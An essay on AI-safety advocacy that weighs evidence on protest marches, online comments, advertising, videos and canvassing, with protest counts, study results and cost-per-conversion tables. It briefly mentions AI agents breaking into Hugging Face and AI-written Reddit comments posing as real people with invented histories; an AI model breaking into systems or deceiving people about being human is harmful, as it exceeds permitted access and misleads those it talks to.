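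MIRI is asking people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence if 100,000 people sign. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that marches can be powerful when they are large but "can send the wrong message if they’re small." The organisers promise about a month's notice once they reach the target. By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, just over 1% of the number needed, and 1,896 had asked for news. In August, MIRI was still inviting people to sign.

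The designer of the pledge page, who posts as Raemon, argued for it in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* when 711 people had signed. He particularly wanted to pass 1,000, because he thought that was about the lowest number at which a visitor would believe the march might happen. The pledge removes the risk of marching alone, but if he is right, people still look at the count before deciding whether signing is worth the trouble.

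Commenters raised other obstacles. One couldn't promise to travel on an unknown date. Another said they might well join, but objected that MIRI seemed to present its beliefs, some of which they didn't share, as those of everyone on the march. Several suggested a lower target or separate targets for different cities. In Granovetter's group, a target of 50 works as well as one of 100, so a target of 10,000 for Washington might be a better start if those marchers then attracted others.

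### How large the protests have been

The largest protests against the AI race have drawn a few hundred people, and estimates vary. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) puts the July march in San Francisco at about 400 people. Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco*, from a German communist newspaper, gives about 350 and calls it the largest American demonstration against AI development. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a figure of over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle.

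In September, marchers in the same city asked the mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI, according to Mediafax's *Extincția este pe masă*. PauseAI's British branch marched from the BBC to Downing Street in November with a placard calling AI the stupidest way to die. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* says only that hundreds took part, so it's unclear whether this march was larger than the one in February.

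| Date | Place | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at its peak; organisers say 500 over the day | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count | Financial Express |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Between 200 and 400 | Financial Express, Hindustan Times, Rote Fahne News |
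| September 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens | Mediafax |
| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Anadolu Agency |

London's protests grew roughly tenfold in the eight months to February. Protests in San Francisco were smaller in September than in July, even though the news about AI had become much more alarming. The September march was on a Thursday, which may have kept people away.

### Rain on the Tea Party

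These counts don't show whether an AI protest changed anyone's mind, and the evidence on other causes comes from much larger protests. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held its first nationwide rallies on 15 April 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, at least 1,000 times as many as joined the July march in San Francisco.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as a natural experiment. The Tea Party movement had scheduled its rallies for the tax filing deadline, so organisers couldn't move them to avoid bad weather. The researchers accounted for each area's usual chance of rain, using weather records going back to 1980.

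Republicans did better in the 2010 congressional elections where the rally had been dry. Their extra votes amounted to about 1.04% of the population, while dry weather had raised attendance by about 0.083% of the population. If rain affected votes only by keeping protesters at home, each additional protester produced

1.04/0.083 = 12.5 votes,

with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21. Put another way, if an additional 0.1% of the population protested, the Republican share of the vote rose by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers also ran the calculation with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none of those dates had a cumulative effect as large.

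The rallies worked partly by raising turnout, and most of the additional voters chose Republicans. They also seem to have persuaded some people, since strong support for the Tea Party was nearly 6 points higher in places where it had not rained on the rally.

Madestam and colleagues doubt that the sight of the crowds was the main reason for the rallies' effects. Sunshine can make a crowd bigger without making its cause more popular, so a sensible observer should learn nothing from the extra people. That argument is not decisive, since most bystanders probably don't allow for the weather. But if members of Congress had simply been impressed by a crowd, the effect on their votes should also have faded as they got better information about public opinion, and it showed no sign of doing so. Interviews with activists suggest another explanation. Many founders of local Tea Party groups first met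 at a rally, and their groups then kept recruiting through personal contact.

An AI march might likewise achieve most through what the marchers do afterwards. The February march in London ended with an assembly where strangers could meet and discuss their fears in small groups. However, the figure of 12 votes probably doesn't apply to AI marches. Four hundred people are about 0.05% of San Francisco's population, so the Tea Party result would predict a swing of nearly one percentage point in the city's next election. That is hard to believe because no party stands for a pause and many of the marchers may have lived elsewhere.

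### Other natural experiments

Studies of the weather at other American protests give more mixed support. Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy studied the first Earth Day, in April 1970. Where it rained that day, people in later surveys were less supportive of environmental spending, and babies born about ten years afterwards had more birth defects, which pollution can cause. Rain on other days did not predict birth defects. The change in attitudes was clear only among people who were under 20 at the time, so the event may have done little to persuade adults.

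Larreboure and González found that women won a larger share of the vote in 2018 in places where more people had joined the 2017 Women's March. Rain didn't predict attendance at that march, so they used a statistical procedure to select a combination of weather measures that did. Selecting measures this way makes a chance result more likely.

Averaging the Tea Party and Women's March results gives about 12 percentage points of vote share for every 1% of the population that protests. If researchers had run two similar studies, found no effect and left them unpublished, including those studies would lower the average to about 6 points, and the margin of error would include zero.

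Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios studied the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and found that the Democratic vote rose more where better weather had allowed larger protests. But weather from a month before the protests predicted the vote almost as well, so rainy places may have differed from dry ones in some other way that affected the election.

### Fourteen waves of protest

Researchers who study one famous movement at a time are likely to pick movements that succeeded. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) reduced this problem by starting with a database of 110,000 American protests and other political gatherings between 2017 and 2022. They identified 14 sudden waves of protest, on subjects such as gun control, immigration, climate and race. They then tracked tweets, internet searches and surveys before and after each wave began,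 including one survey of about 1,000 people every day. They also compared counties with many protesters to counties with few.

When a wave of protests began, people searched for and tweeted about its subject much more, but interest returned to normal within two weeks. Policy views and voting intentions hardly changed. More people named the subject as one of the country's most important problems, which would be a gain in salience. However, this rise almost disappeared in the comparison between counties, and also when Gethin and Pons left out waves that followed a dramatic event. Those events had probably raised salience, and the protests had added little.

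Black Lives Matter was the one clear exception. After a policeman murdered George Floyd in 2020, views on racial discrimination became more liberal and support for the Democrats rose. Size doesn't explain this, because three other waves of protest were larger. The first Women's March alone drew more than 4 million people without any consistent effect on opinion. Exceptional media coverage may explain the difference. In a revised version of their paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), Gethin and Pons suggest that protests that break rules have more effect than orderly ones.

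These results are evidence against the idea that marches persuade the public. Even the smallest protest waves drew up to 30,000 people, dozens of times more than any American AI march. The comparison between counties would not detect an effect that television spread evenly across the country, but the national surveys should have.

The Tea Party study still gives AI campaigners some hope. Gethin and Pons mostly studied subjects on which Americans had taken sides years earlier. The 2009 Tea Party rallies, however, launched a new movement, and the study followed its local groups for the next year and a half. AI risk is also a new issue, and in most places its campaign groups are still recruiting their first members. A march could therefore help build an organisation even if it didn't change public opinion.

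### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

A *radical flank effect* is a change in support for moderate groups caused by the actions of more radical ones. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the motorway around London and stopped traffic on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people shortly before the protests and again shortly afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

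A rise of 3.3 points is probably too large to be chance, since the researchers interviewed the same people twice. If each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error would be about 2 points. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which fits a radical flank effect. But the study had no control group, and the annual United Nations climate summit began the same week. Brent Simpson and colleagues avoided these problems by randomly assigning people to read about activists who used radical or moderate tactics. Reading about one group's radical tactics made people more supportive of a moderate group with the same cause.

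Radical tactics may reduce support for the groups that use them. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, people felt they had less in common with protesters who blocked traffic or damaged property, and became less supportive of the protesters' movement as a result. Moderates can benefit from these tactics only if the public knows they are a different group.

Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, but few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI, partly because their names are so similar. After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, reporters questioned both groups. Mauro Lubrano, who studies violence against technology, warned in Fortune (2026) that it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. Moderate AI groups may therefore benefit less than Friends of the Earth did and receive more of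 the blame.

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, and thinks it would let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. The same article describes members of Pull the Plug interrupting a London hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who filmed the interruption, said she wanted to show people that they weren't powerless. She aimed to mobilise people who were already frightened, and a stunt could do that even if it put off most of the public.

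### Violence

In the April attack, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Substack account under the alleged attacker's name had discussed MIRI's book. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". The posts don't establish that the book led to the attack, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty rather than violence. But another expert told Fortune that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Campaigners who say everyone will die can't rule out that their language has this effect.

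Five months before the petrol bomb, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because of concerns about Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, Fortune reports. In the same month as the petrol bomb, someone angry about data centres fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician. In September, vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Formosa Deportiva reports both of these incidents and Lubrano's prediction that anti-AI violence will become more common if governments ignore demands for accountability.

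Evidence from other causes suggests that violence reduces support for a movement. Omar Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He estimated that they reduced the Democratic vote among white people by about 5.6 percentage points in that year's presidential election, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Gethin and Pons also found that protests seldom provoked a political backlash unless they turned violent. The protests after George Floyd's murder are a partial exception, since some turned violent and support for the Democrats still rose. But most were peaceful, and millions of people had watched a video of the killing. AI campaigners have no comparable footage, and the best-known victim of violence in the dispute over AI is the head of OpenAI.

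### Whether small protests do harm

Commenters on Raemon's post argued about MIRI's warning about small marches. One pointed out that Greta Thunberg began her school strikes alone at 15, and argued that her protest could do little harm because hardly anyone would have heard of her if she had failed. The commenter added that if sparse marches damaged a cause, its opponents would stage fake ones. Another said that in Moscow in 2011, the first big rally against election fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the next drew about twice as many because people had seen that it was safe to come.

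Raemon first said that marches of 10,000 would achieve almost nothing, then withdrew this and argued that building up through smaller marches would take too much effort. He thinks a march of 100,000 might take about as much work as one of 10,000, since either would need help from famous people who may not want to help twice. He also noted that the first rally in Moscow was already enormous. He would gladly attend one protest but finds the thought of a series exhausting, and he expects a long-running movement to turn into a general campaign against technology, which politicians could more easily dismiss.

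Thunberg's example says little about the chances of success, because nobody remembers the people who sat outside a parliament and went home unnoticed. It does support the claim that a protest does little harm if it fails unnoticed. A small protest is riskier if it gets noticed, as it may if journalists come or an opponent films it. A bystander who has never heard of AI risk might then associate the idea with thirty people in matching T-shirts. When commenters proposed flags for MIRI's march, Raemon thought that one design, a black and red hand, made the marchers look like a paramilitary force. He agreed that a campaign's supporters should not look frightening, even though its message should be.

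London's protests are evidence in favour of starting small. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that the tiny protest of summer 2025 had led to the much larger march in February. Other groups and eight months of news also contributed to the march, but the first protest clearly didn't prevent it and gave organisers practice before larger crowds arrived.

Neither side has tested how a small crowd affects a stranger's opinion, though the test would be cheap. Researchers could show people a news photograph of 30, 300 or 30,000 marchers with the same placards, or a photograph of an unrelated event, then ask how many Americans they think are worried about AI and how worried they are themselves. If the photograph of 30 marchers lowered either answer compared with the unrelated photograph, MIRI would be right to wait. Otherwise, a group with thirty members has little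 reason not to march, especially if it also collects the names of people who stop to talk.

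## Posts, comments, videos and advertisements online

PauseAI encourages volunteers to film their conversations at street stalls, because a video can reach far more people than the stall itself. Publishing a video costs almost nothing, and the view count starts rising within minutes. But even a million views don't show whether a campaign changed many minds or none, because the count includes people who scrolled past, already agreed or watched to laugh. On X, a post can gain a view simply by appearing on someone's screen.

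### From a view to a letter

Suppose a group uploads a 12-minute video about superintelligence and ends it by asking viewers to write to their representative. The rates in this table are invented.

| Stage | Share who continue from the previous stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the title | | 1,000,000 |
| Start the video | 4% | 40,000 |
| Are still watching when the request comes | 25% | 10,000 |
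| Become more worried because of the video | 5% | 500 |
| Write a letter | 2% | 10 |

The group's video would have 40,000 views and bring in ten letters from people it had persuaded. The group would probably get more letters from viewers who were already worried. If 6,000 of them watched to the end and 1% of those wrote, they would send another 60 letters. The video would then have mainly mobilised people who were already worried, even if the group had made it to change minds.

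Because the shares multiply, a gain at one stage can disappear at the next. A frightening title might double the number of people who start the video, but if the extra viewers leave within seconds, no more people will hear the request. Creators can see how many people clicked and how long they watched, but to measure the 5% in the table, the group would need to survey similar people who hadn't seen the video.

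The platform is also more likely to show the title to people who have watched similar things before. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* argues that posts on X mostly reach people who have already decided what the AI debate is about, such as competition with China or free speech, and who won't change their minds. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks, replied that some of Yudkowsky's posts and some podcast interviews have had millions of views, which is too many for a bubble. The audience could still be a bubble, because a million views could come from 100,000 people who each saw ten posts.

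### How comments affect readers

Suppose Dana, the nurse, reads a balanced news article about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and then the comments below it. The comments could change her opinion of AI or her impression of what other people think about it.

*Are online users influenced by what other users say?* (Chen and Xia, 2024) combined 44 studies of comments that supported or opposed the message above them. Readers' beliefs and attitudes moved towards the comments, with a correlation of 0.29. If the groups were equal in size, the average reader of supportive comments agreed with the message more than about 73% of readers of hostile comments did, where 50% would mean no difference. For behaviour, the correlation was only 0.09, equivalent to about 57%. Both figures compare supportive comments with hostile ones, so the effect of either kind compared with no comments is probably smaller.

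People with weak opinions seem to be the easiest to sway. In *Influence of social media comments on opinions about news*, a preprint, 220 Americans and 220 Germans saw real Facebook headlines with real comments underneath. Their opinions moved towards the comments, especially when they had no strong attitude beforehand or had little confidence in their first answer. Many people have weak opinions on AI risk. However, the participants gave their opinions both before and after reading the comments, so part of the shift may be a demand effect, in which people change their answers because they think the researchers expect it.

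Comments also affect people's estimates of public opinion. In an experiment with 1,510 people, Soffer and Gordoni, in *The role of user comments in estimation of the public opinion climate*, found that negative comments lowered readers' estimates of public support for the issue in the article. It made little difference whether the commenters told personal stories. A few sneering replies could give someone worried about AI the mistaken impression that hardly anyone shares the worry.

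### Rude comments about a new technology

The best-known experiment on comments and technological risk concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues chose this topic because few people knew much about it (*The “Nasty Effect”*, 2014). According to the researchers' college, 2,338 Americans took part (UW-Madison CALS, 2013). They read a balanced blog post, and the researchers varied whether the comments below it were civil or included insults.

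The insults polarized readers. They could make people see either more or less risk in nanotechnology, depending on their existing views of it, and religious and less religious readers also diverged. An average across all readers could hide both effects.

If the "nasty effect" applies to AI, a campaigner who insults a sceptic under a news article may make worried readers more worried and doubtful readers more dismissive. The evidence is thin, though. *Gibt es den „Nasty Effect“?* (2020), a small replication at the University of Zurich, tested 162 people and found the effect for nuclear power but not for nanotechnology. If it divided them equally, only about 40 people saw each kind of comment about each technology, which gives a margin of error of more than 0.4 standard deviations. The replication is too small to refute the original study, but its mixed results mean the effect is not established.

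### The first vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether early votes on a comment influence later ones. In a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, they randomly altered comments' ratings. MIT News reports that when they had raised a comment's rating, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to vote it up (for example, a 6.6% chance instead of 5%). The advantage accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

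Lowering a comment's rating didn't have the same lasting effect. It attracted some additional negative votes, but even more people voted the comment back up. The researchers found herding after positive votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about IT, economics or general news. An article about AI could appear under several of these headings, so the result doesn't show whether a positive vote would raise the ratings of comments on it.

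A group with 20 volunteers could try to exploit this by voting for one another's comments as soon as they appear. Aral warned that political operatives might do so. Platforms generally forbid it, and an AI safety group that got caught would give its opponents good reason to call its public support fake. The tactic might also achieve little, because the experiment measured votes for a comment and not whether readers believed it.

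### Who writes the comments

Campaigners who judge public opinion by the replies they get will usually be wrong, because a few people write most of the posts. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that, among American adults on Twitter, the most active tenth wrote 80% of the group's tweets.

*The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) found in three national surveys that interest in politics was 12 to 24 percentage points higher among people who comment on politics online than among those who don't. Commenters were also more likely to be strong supporters of a party and to hold polarised opinions.

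Kim and colleagues collected about 6.5 million Facebook comments on 11,305 posts by news organisations from 11 days in October 2018. To find out how a representative public would sound, they asked 2,200 Americans, including people who never comment, what they would write under a selection of the same posts. Software estimated what share of readers would call each comment so rude or disrespectful that it might drive people away. The average was 0.33 for the real comments and 0.19 for the survey responses, making the real comments 77% more toxic.

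Part of that gap may arise because commenters behave worse among strangers on Facebook than when answering a pollster. In the survey, people who said they commented on politics about once a day or more were only slightly ruder than people who never did.

Rude comments also get more attention. The ruder a comment was, the more likes it got, until it was ruder than about 80% of the others. Beyond that point, likes fell. When Kim and colleagues randomly showed some people the two most-liked comments on a post, those who saw the rudest ones wrote ruder comments themselves, and their average toxicity score rose from 0.21 to 0.33. In tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, William Brady and colleagues found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more sharing.

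Social media can give the wrong impression of which view of AI is more common. Kunihiro Miyazaki and colleagues analysed three million tweets about generative AI from January 2019 to March 2023 and found that they were generally positive, although illustrators' tweets were very negative. In Pew's surveys from 2022 and 2023, far more Americans were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited. Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than generative AI specifically, but someone who had read only the tweets would have badly underestimated the public's unease.

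Some online comments are written by AI. In 2025, moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to post more than 1,700 comments there. The accounts had invented personal histories, and users argued with them for months as if they were real people. A volunteer who replies to critics of AI safety online can't be sure that any of them are real people, and readers have the same reason to doubt the volunteer.

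### Advertisements

A group can avoid some of these problems by paying a platform to show its message to the people it chooses. The best evidence on whether such advertising persuades people comes from American presidential elections. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Each week, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them what they thought of the candidates.

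On average, an advertisement moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction, equivalent to one viewer in 20 moving by a whole point and the rest not moving. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.1, so it may have been zero. These people had agreed to take a survey and nearly all of them noticed the advertisement, whereas many would have scrolled past it on a phone.

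The experiments also suggest that a campaign is unlikely to find one advertisement that works far better than the rest. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. Results varied between experiments by little more than chance would produce. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest weekly effect as 0.43 points, correcting the original's "more than +0.5". If researchers had published only the experiment with that result and a few other striking ones, readers would have concluded that advertising can be very powerful and started to theorise about why.

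Canvassers did better in a primary than in general elections, but Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements were no more effective in primaries and, if anything, less so. AI campaigners' advertisements may therefore not do better just because most people know less about superintelligence than about Donald Trump, though advertisements about issues may differ from those about candidates.

Minali Aggarwal and colleagues tested a much longer campaign during a real election. Over eight months in 2020, a Democratic-aligned campaign spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements against Trump and in favour of Joe Biden. The experiment included two million voters in five closely contested states who seemed persuadable and didn't follow politics closely. The advertisers excluded a random group of these voters from the advertising, and Aggarwal and colleagues then used public records to check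 who had voted.

Overall, the advertisements didn't change turnout by a detectable amount. They seem to have raised it by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, although the second figure alone could easily be chance. The increase is small for eight months of advertising, at one additional voter for every 250 Biden supporters. Because the ballot is secret, the records can't show whether anyone switched candidates, so this was a better test of mobilisation than of persuasion.

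An AI safety group could copy the design at a smaller scale. It could take a list of 200,000 people, advertise to a random half and count how many from each half signed up as volunteers. If about 0.1% would have signed up anyway, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.001 × 0.999/100,000 ) = 0.028 percentage points.

An increase from 0.1% to 0.15% would therefore be detectable, although it would mean only 50 more volunteers. Comparing two advertisements is difficult because a platform usually shows each one to the people its software predicts will respond to it. If a message about children gets more clicks than one about extinction, the reason may only be that it was shown to more receptive people.

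### What a minute of video costs

Long videos keep people's attention for longer than advertisements do, and several donors to AI safety have paid for them. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to compare channels in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health programmes. They measured *quality-adjusted viewer-minutes* per dollar, calculated as

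views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment, divided by cost.

The audience factor is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys something important, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. For example, someone who wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might score a video that calls for a pause at only 0.5.

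Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that YouTube advertising buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10. These two comparison figures are not adjusted for quality, however, and the adjustment accounts for much of the difference. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times the figure for advertising. Multiplying by an audience factor of 12 raises this to 380, nearly fifty times the figure for advertising, before any adjustment for alignment.

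They based the 12 on asking about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. Nearly everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Michaël Trazzi, the DeepMind hunger striker, who also makes videos, replied that people may think of Miles first because he was the earliest.

Trazzi also disputed the data on his own TikTok channel, which had scored 18. He said the listed viewing time was too low by a factor of ten and the channel had cost $8,000, not $24,000, which would raise the score to 389. Abramovitch answered that the cost should be $26,000 because Trazzi had worked for several weeks unpaid. Combining Trazzi's viewing time with Abramovitch's cost gives a score of about 120.

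Viewing time was often a guess as well. Where creators hadn't supplied data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. Trazzi reported about 40% for a good 12-minute video but 12% for his most popular podcasts, so the assumption could make a podcast look almost three times as cost-effective as it is. He added that some podcasts buy part of their audience through advertising, which Abramovitch didn't mind because the advertising counts as a cost.

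Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to justify paying 20 new creators for three months of full-time work. Existing channels achieved that figure, and Abramovitch and Chen warn that their own averages don't show what the next dollar would buy. New creators have no audience yet, so most will probably do worse at first, though one success could make up for many failures.

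None of these estimates measures whether viewers changed their minds. Paying people to watch or read is more expensive, but it makes the effect easier to study. When Wilson tested short texts about AI risk, 80 of his readers came from a paid survey service and cost $125.71 in total, or about two minutes of reading per dollar. For a few thousand dollars, a channel could pay people to watch either its best video or an unrelated one, then question both groups a month later. If the video had no lasting effect on paid viewers, it probably wouldn't change the minds of many unpaid viewers, since many of them leave early.

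### Who pays the creators

The animated channel Rational Animations told Abramovitch and Chen that it had received about $4.4 million in grants. At least $2.8 million came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, spent about $126,000, including staff time, on a single video for its channel AI in Context. On the other side of the debate, Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in late 2025.

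A grant doesn't show that a creator is insincere, and most of the creators funded on the safety side were probably worried about AI before anyone paid them. But a viewer who hears the same warning on three channels may count it as three independent opinions, even if one donor supports them all. Creators could easily address this by naming their donors in the video.

### Signing and sharing

Many online campaigns ask for something small, such as signing a petition or sharing a post. Campaigners hope this leads people to do more, while critics call it "slacktivism" and suspect it replaces anything more useful. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested both ideas in a series of experiments published in 2014. Some participants gave token support publicly, for instance by wearing a poppy or openly joining a Facebook group, while others did something equivalent in private. The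 researchers then asked them for more substantial help, such as donating or volunteering.

People who gave token support in private later helped more than those who gave it in public. Kristofferson and colleagues explain that someone who joins a group openly has already made a good impression on others, so they have less to gain from a second act. Someone who signs privately is more likely to consider how signing reflects their values, and then wants to act consistently with them. The difference was smaller when people saw the cause's values as close to their own.

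People who gave token support publicly were generally about as willing to help afterwards as people who hadn't been asked for any. The results suggest that sharing a post doesn't lead people to do more, and give less support to the idea that it makes them less willing to act. Sharing could still be worthwhile. If Dana shares a post about AI risk under her own name, her colleagues learn that she is worried, which may matter more than what she does next. If she signs a petition privately, her colleagues don't find out, but she may be more willing to come to a meeting. A campaign that wants volunteers should probably let people sign privately, then immediately ask them to do something more demanding.

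These experiments used charities and other familiar causes. Nobody appears to have tested the same thing with AI risk, where the larger request might be to join a protest that the person's friends would find strange.

### Reaching a few people who matter

A video can be worth making even if it persuades hardly anyone. If one viewer in 50,000 becomes an organiser, a video with a million views produces 20 organisers. Three people credited Miles with their careers in Abramovitch and Chen's informal survey of about 50 people. This is weak evidence that videos have such an effect, since the survey was small and the three might have found the subject anyway. There are probably others whom the survey didn't reach.

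Online posts can also reach the public indirectly. The Existential Risk Observatory's founder points out that journalists use X. Journalists treated it as news when Geoffrey Hinton raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to between 10% and 20%. The founder says the organisation's research found that warnings had the largest effect when they came from a leading AI professor in an outlet that people trust, and that longer items had more effect than shorter ones. A post that prompts a newspaper to interview such a professor could therefore have more effect than its own readership suggests. People who work at AI companies also read X, so a detailed technical argument there may reach an engineer who would never stop at a stall.

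Online posts also have the advantage of speed. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group could publish an explanation the same afternoon, while a march would have taken weeks to organise. People who were already worried could find PauseAI's sign-up page on the day they decided to do something. If a group gave each post its own link, it could see which ones lead to sign-ups, but it would still need to ask new members how they first heard about AI risk, because the last post someone clicked may have had little to do with why they joined.

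## In-person and online campaigning compared

An in-person conversation probably persuades a larger share of the people it reaches than an online message does. But showing someone an advertisement can cost hundreds of times less than talking to them, so a campaign with a fixed budget might still persuade more people online. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two methods for AI risk. Studies of other causes suggest that which method persuades more people per dollar depends mostly on how long the effects last and how much each conversation costs, and campaigners rarely know either.

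### Lasting conversions per dollar

The quantity to compare is

lasting conversions per dollar = effect per contact × share of the effect that persists ÷ cost per contact.

The effect per contact is the percentage of people reached who change because of the contact.

In Kalla and Broockman's canvass about immigration, people who came to the door for the full conversation were 4.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to strongly support legal status for certain immigrants brought to the country as children. The overall effect on policy views shrank from 0.11 standard deviations in the first survey to 0.08 three to six months later, so about 73% of it lasted.

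The advertisement's effect on voting intentions, 0.7 points, comes from experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar of YouTube advertising buys 8 minutes of viewing, so 30 seconds costs about 6 cents. The remaining two numbers are assumptions.

| | Doorstep conversation | 30-second advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per contact | 4.7 points (published) | 0.7 points (published, but may be zero) |
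| Share that persists | 73% (published) | 5% (assumed) |
| Cost per contact | $20 (assumed) | $0.0625 (from a published estimate) |
| Lasting conversions per $1,000 | 1.7 | 5.6 |

The figure of $20 per conversation assumes that a canvasser costs $40 an hour, including travel and training, and has two full conversations in that hour. The 5% is a guess based on the Texas television experiment, in which most of the effect disappeared within a week.

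With these numbers, the advertisement is cheaper. One lasting conversion takes about 2,900 views, for a total of $180, or 29 conversations, for a total of $580. But changing a single number can reverse the result. Two of the alternatives below come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They paid professional canvassers £140 (roughly $185) an hour and found that only 5% of human persuaders' effect remained after five to ten months.

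| Change from the first table | Conversations, per $1,000 | Advertisements, per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 1% of the advertisement's effect persists | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Volunteers bring the cost of a conversation down to $5 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers cost $185 an hour | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% of the conversation's effect persists | 0.1 | 5.6 |

Conversations are more cost-effective than the advertisement if less than about 1.5% of the advertisement's effect persists, or if a conversation costs less than about $6. Groups with unpaid volunteers may well keep the cost that low, though those volunteers could be doing other work.

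The advertisement's apparent advantage also depends on a number that nobody can realistically check. If 5% of a 0.7-point effect persists, the lasting change is 0.035 percentage points. For a share p near 50%, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ needs

15.7 × p(1 − p)/δ²

people per group, which here is about 32 million. A lasting effect on one person in 2,900 would be worth having at this price, but no survey could distinguish it from no effect at all. The lasting effect of a doorstep conversation is about 100 times larger, so an ordinary research budget can measure it.

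The two published effects aren't fully comparable either, because one is on strong support for a policy and the other is on intention to vote for a candidate. The 4.7 points are also probably an average over several months of surveys. If so, multiplying by 73% slightly understates the conversation's lasting effect.

A campaign's average costs can understate the cost of expanding it. Campaigns & Elections' *Why the Cost-Per-Vote Formula Needs to Change* notes that campaigners seldom calculate what the last vote costs, although they win the cheapest votes first. An AI advocacy group will probably show its first advertisements to the most receptive viewers and send its first canvassers to the friendliest neighbourhoods, so an additional $1,000 may achieve much less than the average $1,000 already spent.

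### Getting people to vote

Researchers have compared channels most thoroughly in trials of voter turnout, which test mobilisation. Shortly before the November 1998 election, Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven to visits, letters, telephone calls or no contact. Visits raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly and calls didn't raise it at all. The estimate for visits was about 6 percentage points, according to Gerber and Green (1999), in *Does canvassing increase voter turnout?*

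The callers and the canvassers gave people the same information, so the message can't be why only the visits worked. J-PAL's *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* suggests that a visit may be more memorable, make people feel more connected to the election or convey more urgency. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

Later trials found that telephone calls can work, particularly when volunteers make them. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, by Mann and Haenschen, re-analysed 240 American trials that Green and Gerber had collected. The table shows its estimates for national elections. For visits and calls, the last column is the effect on people reached multiplied by the share of people campaigners typically reach.

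| Channel | Extra turnout among people reached | Share reached | Extra turnout among everyone targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep visit | 3.1 points | 25–30% | 0.8–0.9 points |
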